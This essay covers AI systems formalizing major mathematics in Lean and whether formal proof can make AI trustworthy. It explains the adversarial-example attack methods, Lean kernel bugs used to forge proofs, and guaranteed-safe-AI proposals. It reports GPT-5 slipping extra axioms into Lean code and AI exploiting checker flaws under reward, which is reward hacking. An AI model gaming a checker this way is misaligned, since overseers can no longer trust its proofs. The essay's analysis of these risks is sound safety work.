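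Gauss had considerable human help. Auguste Poiroux answered questions for the company on the Lean community's forum. He explained in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025) that people had written the blueprint, a plan of all the statements and proofs in ordinary mathematical language, although a language model had drafted some of the proofs. When Gauss got stuck, it reported whether a statement was mistranslated, a step was too big or the human text was wrong. A mathematician then added intermediate steps. People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Three of the files adapted code from an existing human project on the prime number theorem, led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao.

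Lean users congratulated the company but had many criticisms of the code. David Renshaw ran an automatic search and found lemmas that duplicated others or followed trivially from Mathlib. Filippo Nuccio noticed that the code never used Lean's main devices for organising concepts, which a human team would have used in a project of that size. Jason Rute counted about 30 definitions, all of them basic, and doubted that the approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem. Kim Morrison wanted to see whether Gauss could repair its proofs when Lean and Mathlib changed.

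The human team's project had taken about 18 months, and Rute thought the contrast with three weeks might annoy people, since many of the team's members were learning Lean as they went. He wrote that Math, Inc. had in some ways "scooped" the team and could do the same to its next project. When asked, Buzzard said he would be "elated" if the company did this to his own project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Poiroux had opened the discussion by saying the company wanted to make the technology useful to the community. He conceded that the blueprint was unusually dense, but said Gauss had handled larger gaps as the work went on.

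The company worked with the human team on its next large project. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* describes how Gauss helped to verify the densest packings of equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Sidharth Hariharan, Maryna Viazovska and their colleagues had been formalizing the 8-dimensional case since 2024, and had written a detailed blueprint and much of the code. Math, Inc. joined them in November 2025. The team had expected to need six more months, but Gauss eventually proved everything that remained in five days.

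The 24-dimensional case is the better evidence for Szegedy's plan. Gauss formalized it in two weeks from the original research paper, with no blueprint, and searched the literature for what it needed. It had one advantage, because the 24-dimensional proof uses techniques similar to those in the 8-dimensional one, which were already in Lean. The whole formalization grew from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines by February 2026. Gauss had also cut the code from a peak of 500,000 lines and improved its style, which partly answers the complaints about quality. The company promised to work with the maintainers to keep the code usable.

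It is unclear how much of this success came from training on formal mathematics. Several people on the forum suspected that Gauss was a set of tools built around existing language models. Matthew Ballard recalled Szegedy talking on a podcast about GPT-5's tendency to slip extra axioms into Lean code, and did not think this was a coincidence. If they were right, much of Gauss's ability came from models that other companies had trained for general use.

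### General-purpose models write Lean at scale

Those models soon produced more than it had. In a post on his blog, Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard explained that the unit distance result had seemed so hard to formalize because it rests on a theorem from number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Within a week of the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the easier part, that the theorem implies the counterexample. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the company's model Sol to a complete formal proof. Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about half the size of Mathlib, which had taken nine years to write. Buzzard found the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent".

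An internal Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Buzzard reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The formalization was over 13.4 million lines long. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the human instructions were fragments such as "Push Mazur to be done soon", which referred to one of the required theorems. The same agents had failed at the task before they had a platform for coordinating their work. They followed an account of the proof published in 1995, so Buzzard thought the formalization added essentially nothing new to what was known about Fermat's Last Theorem. He was impressed that AI could now formalize thousands of pages of literature from end to end.

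This is a mixed result for Szegedy. Autoformalization works, at a scale that would have seemed absurd in 2019. He had expected it to come before superhuman problem solving, but it did not clearly do so. In 2026, general-purpose models that were already good at reasoning and writing code achieved both within a few months. Their skill in Lean seems to be more a result of that general ability than the source of it.

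### Formal proof as a training signal and a check

There is still a case for giving formal proof a larger role, because a proof assistant's instant feedback can guide a search as well as training. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which language models propose strategies and Lean verifies each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The problems were far less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, but formal proof helped the agent find the answers.

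The evidence is much stronger for formal proof as a check on finished work. In July, Mathew sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's about group schemes, geometric objects that generalize groups. Buzzard replied that he did not read AI-written informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Claude Fable produced one in four hours, and Buzzard convinced himself in less than five minutes that the answer was right. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published three results on fluid equations in September but held back a fourth because its Lean verification was unfinished.

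Formalization can also correct the human literature. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, who describe the work in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument and had to use a different one.

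The Riemann proof depended completely on formal checking, because nobody could have refereed its 17 million lines by hand. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several separate programs then checked the proof.

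Lean code doesn't automatically provide such assurance. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard looked at 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the conjecture's corollaries.

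AI can now generate roughly as much code as Szegedy wants for Mathlib. Axiom's proof alone is nearly 19 times as long as Mathlib is now. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathised with the ambition but were deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They thought that doing this poorly was more likely to cause "lasting damage" than good. Millions of lines written to prove one theorem are useful as a library only if other people or machines can build on them.

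## Formal verification as a basis for trusting AI

Six years before his first forecast, Szegedy helped discover that neural networks that do well on ordinary inputs can fail on inputs designed to fool them. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of how a network will behave under attack. He now presents formal proof as a kind of reasoning that is much harder to subvert.

### Adversarial examples

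Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Write the image as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, the network as a function f, and the wrong label as l. They wanted the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimized

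c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss is small when the network confidently gives the label l, and c sets the price of a large change. A standard optimization algorithm adjusted the pixels, and the researchers searched for a value of c at which the label flipped.

They succeeded with every image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, the changes averaged about 0.65% of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, and the network labelled a whole set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read them. The changes also carried over between networks, so an attacker may not need access to the target network. Images designed to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, which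 made no errors under stronger random noise.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient ∇ₓJ lists how J would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever makes the answer worse.

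A simple linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. A picture of a cat scores −4. Brightening each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkening the others by 0.01 adds only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per pixel, but over 10,000 pixels this adds 10, so the score rises to +6 and the output changes to "dog". In general, the score rises by ε · m · n, where ε is the size of the change to each pixel, m is the average size of the weights, and n is the number of pixels. In a picture of 100 pixels, the same change would add only 0.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score of the 10,000-pixel picture by about 0.1.

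On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the one-step attack made a stronger, non-linear network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the same kind of network on both attacked and ordinary images cut the error rate under attack to 17.9%, though the network was still confident when it was wrong.

Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that real networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which makes the explanation doubtful, although the attack works. Researchers still had no general defence in 2025 and 2026. Training against known attacks helps until someone finds a new one. Language models have a similar weakness, since carefully chosen text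 can lead them to ignore their instructions.

### Szegedy's case, and his record on AI risk

In his September 2025 interview, Szegedy distinguished the informal reasoning of language models from the provably correct reasoning of formal systems. TWIML AI summarized his view of informal reasoning as "prone to errors and subversion", and of the formal approach as a robust path towards AI safety. A model's argument in English may contain a mistake, or someone may have manipulated the model into writing a persuasive falsehood, so a careful reader has to consider the author as well as the text. The author of a formal proof matters much less, because the proof checker's kernel applies fixed rules to each step and persuasive wording does not affect the result. In principle, people could safely accept a theorem from an AI they did not trust.

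There is little public record of Szegedy's own views on existential risk. The interview summary is in the show's words. When Morph Labs hired him in 2025, the company's Jesse Han said in *Infrastructure for the Singularity* that Szegedy would help to build "verified superintelligence". Han also traced all problems of alignment to the shortcomings of natural language, but that was Han's theory. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A commenter on *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI safety?* found only one member of xAI's founding team among the listed signatories, and it was not Szegedy, but noted that the list was incomplete. People also leave statements unsigned for many reasons, so his absence from the list is no basis for calling him a sceptic about AI risk.

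Szegedy's co-authorship of a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al.), is the best evidence that he takes the subject seriously. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that powerful AI systems need mathematical guarantees of safety because tests cannot provide enough confidence. Szegedy was one of six "core authors" out of 17 in total, but David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting, so he may not share every view in it.

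How much a formal proof can do for safety depends on its subject. A theorem concerns mathematical objects, which are exactly what their definitions make them. A proof about a program also relies on the computer that runs the program. To prove that an AI's effects are safe, someone has to describe the part of the world the AI will affect.

### Theorems, and bugs in the checker

Nobody can read the millions of lines in the 2026 formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, so confidence in the proofs depends on the checking software, which had failed in July.

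On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a small proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after his report.

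The bug concerned definitions that nest one type of object inside another, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the nested parts with simpler auxiliary types. NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, explains that the kernel did not check the parts it replaced, so it could accept badly formed ones.

It was the second such fix in a week. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not affect comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The bug that Kumar exploited did affect comparator, according to Lean's notes on the later fix. A separately written checker called nanoda did not share the bug, but Kumar found an unrelated one in nanoda and wrote an invalid proof that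 both checkers accepted. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that soundness bugs have also turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too, because anyone who relies on Lean's blue tick is trusting more code than the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking an implausibly short proof as correct. The bug was in the code that cuts up strings of text, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

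These bugs weaken Szegedy's case but do not overturn it. Each forgery relied on a specific flaw, and once the developers fixed it, anyone could recheck old proofs with the corrected software, which is not possible for a library of informal arguments. Using several independent checkers also helps because a forged proof has to pass all of them, although Kumar showed that this is possible.

The harder problem is that the author of a proof still matters. An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on a flaw in the kernel, but training that rewards an AI whenever the checker accepts its proof also rewards it for finding such flaws. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean forum in December that an AI might exploit anything from misplaced variables to a true soundness bug, though he said this had been rare so far. A proof from an untrusted AI therefore needs more scrutiny than one from a colleague, even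 when both pass the same check.

### Programs

A proof about a program shows that the code meets a specification for every possible input, which testing cannot do. But the specification has to be right. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This is the same problem of statement fidelity, except that a mistake can now end up in working software.

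In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the AI version of this work "vericoding". A person writes the specification, the AI writes the program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small checker examines the proof. AI systems succeeded at 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, compared with 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Much of the gap is probably because Dafny finds more of the proof automatically than the other tools do, which leaves less for the AI to write.

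Autoformalization could help supply the specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could infer what old software was meant to do, settle the details with its users, and write a replacement with a proof that it is free of bugs. Users would need to be closely involved, because a system that infers the specification from the code alone might mistake a security hole for intended behavior and reproduce it.

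Even a correct proof depends on assumptions. In 2026, developers used Lean to prove that a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, was correct. Testing later exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the underlying C++ code whose soundness the proof depended on.

The software engineer Andrew Dickson gives a larger example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander's software to fail. The result did not cover a defective transistor or the effects of the Martian atmosphere. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

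### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* tries to bring that remaining risk into the proof as well. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

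| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (levels 0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 4: formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
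| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can work out how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered, and a level 10 verifier produces a proof short enough for people to read.

The verifier can check each of the neural network's outputs, and block any action that comes without a satisfactory proof, without proving anything about the network's internals. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis objects that even a small model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle. The model's size matters much less if the tools check only its outputs.

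The paper's account of how to build such a verifier draws on Szegedy's 2020 plan for autoformalization. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a system confined to a proof assistant would be safer because it would know little about the outside world and have little opportunity to seek power. But the strongest provers of 2026 are general-purpose models that know a great deal about the world, so they largely lack this safeguard.

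One of the paper's examples applies these components to DNA synthesis. Laboratories order DNA by sending a sequence to a machine that makes it, and someone could order part of a dangerous virus. The specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI "bioengineering agent" receives each order and must verify that the risk of harm is below a conservative limit before the machine makes the DNA.

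The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each order counts as a step and ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, for 100 orders, and 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 orders would require a model that is wrong at most about once in 100,000 orders. An error rate measured on ordinary orders is also a poor guide when an attacker is looking for the orders the model gets wrong.

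The specification is just as difficult. "Harm" has no agreed definition, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimizes for it. At level 4, a neural network would supply the meaning of such concepts. But a network that recognizes harm may have adversarial examples, a weakness Szegedy helped to discover, and an AI searching for an acceptable plan could find one. The verifier would then correctly prove that the network classifies a dangerous plan as harmless.

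In response to doubts about world models, the paper persuasively argues that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal one at least states them so that others can challenge them. It also argues that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, people can build accurate enough world models. This is less convincing because the AI's knowledge might exist only in its weights, in a form that no expert could audit.

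### Dickson's critique and the replies

In August 2024 Dickson argued that such guarantees would not arrive in time for the threats that matter most. The central point was that proofs work on symbols, and the models that connect symbols to the physical world are rough. Self-driving cars use formal methods, but nobody can prove that the cars won't crash. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the initial state of the system it describes, and years of work at Google had mapped only a millionth of a human brain.

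Dickson also questioned whether anyone could check that a finished proof applies to the actual machine. The buyer of a DNA machine might confirm that the proof is valid, but would have to physically inspect the machine continually to know that it matches the one in the proof and has no hidden back door or faulty circuit. The user of an internet chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all.

One commenter called this a straw man, because a useful proof would not have to simulate a human body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes much narrower guarantees, such as machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Steve Omohundro, another of its core authors, developed this idea in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A regulator would cryptographically sign the sequences it approved as safe, and the machine would make only sequences with a valid signature.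 The machine would erase its keys if someone tampered with the hardware. The proof would cover the signatures and circuits, but people would still decide which sequences are safe.

This is a good answer for DNA machines, but it guarantees much less. The regulator could still sign a dangerous sequence by mistake, and the hardware would have to detect every kind of tampering that matters. It also helps only where people can list in advance what to allow.

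Omohundro also argued that people can prove things about a physical system without fully simulating it. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys m·a = −k·x, where x is the weight's displacement from its rest position, a its acceleration, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. If v is the velocity, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero. So E stays constant, and since ½kx² can never exceed E, we know without calculating the weight's path that it can never move further than √(2E/k) from its rest position. Another commenter doubted that such simple proofs exist for complex systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of these systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still impose limits and prove that the systems stay within them.

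Omohundro also argued that guarantees about the physical world need not be rough or short-lived, since engineers use models to build bridges that stand for centuries. Lean could check that an AI's design follows the engineers' rules. A critic replied that those rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro conceded that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why people needed proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers. The critic's argument is stronger, because someone has to specify that class, and an attack nobody thought of would fall outside it.

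The same difficulty arises with software alone. A programmer can prove that a program meets its specification, but a third commenter asked how anyone could prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to describe every system the program might reach, including undiscovered flaws.

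Omohundro's more modest goal was to protect infrastructure from hostile AI. Power grids, data centres and laboratory machines would accept a design or command from an untrusted AI only if it came with a proof that it obeyed fixed rules. That seems achievable for some systems, and it would be valuable even if nobody ever proved an AI safe as a whole. It would not stop an AI from building its own facilities out of reach, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge".

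Dickson expected AI to help substantially with proving theorems, but not with modelling the world or specifying harm, at least until superintelligence arrived. Since then, AI systems have become able to prove major theorems and often write verified code. But no leading AI company can prove that its models' effects on the world will be safe, and the companies still rely mainly on testing and monitoring.
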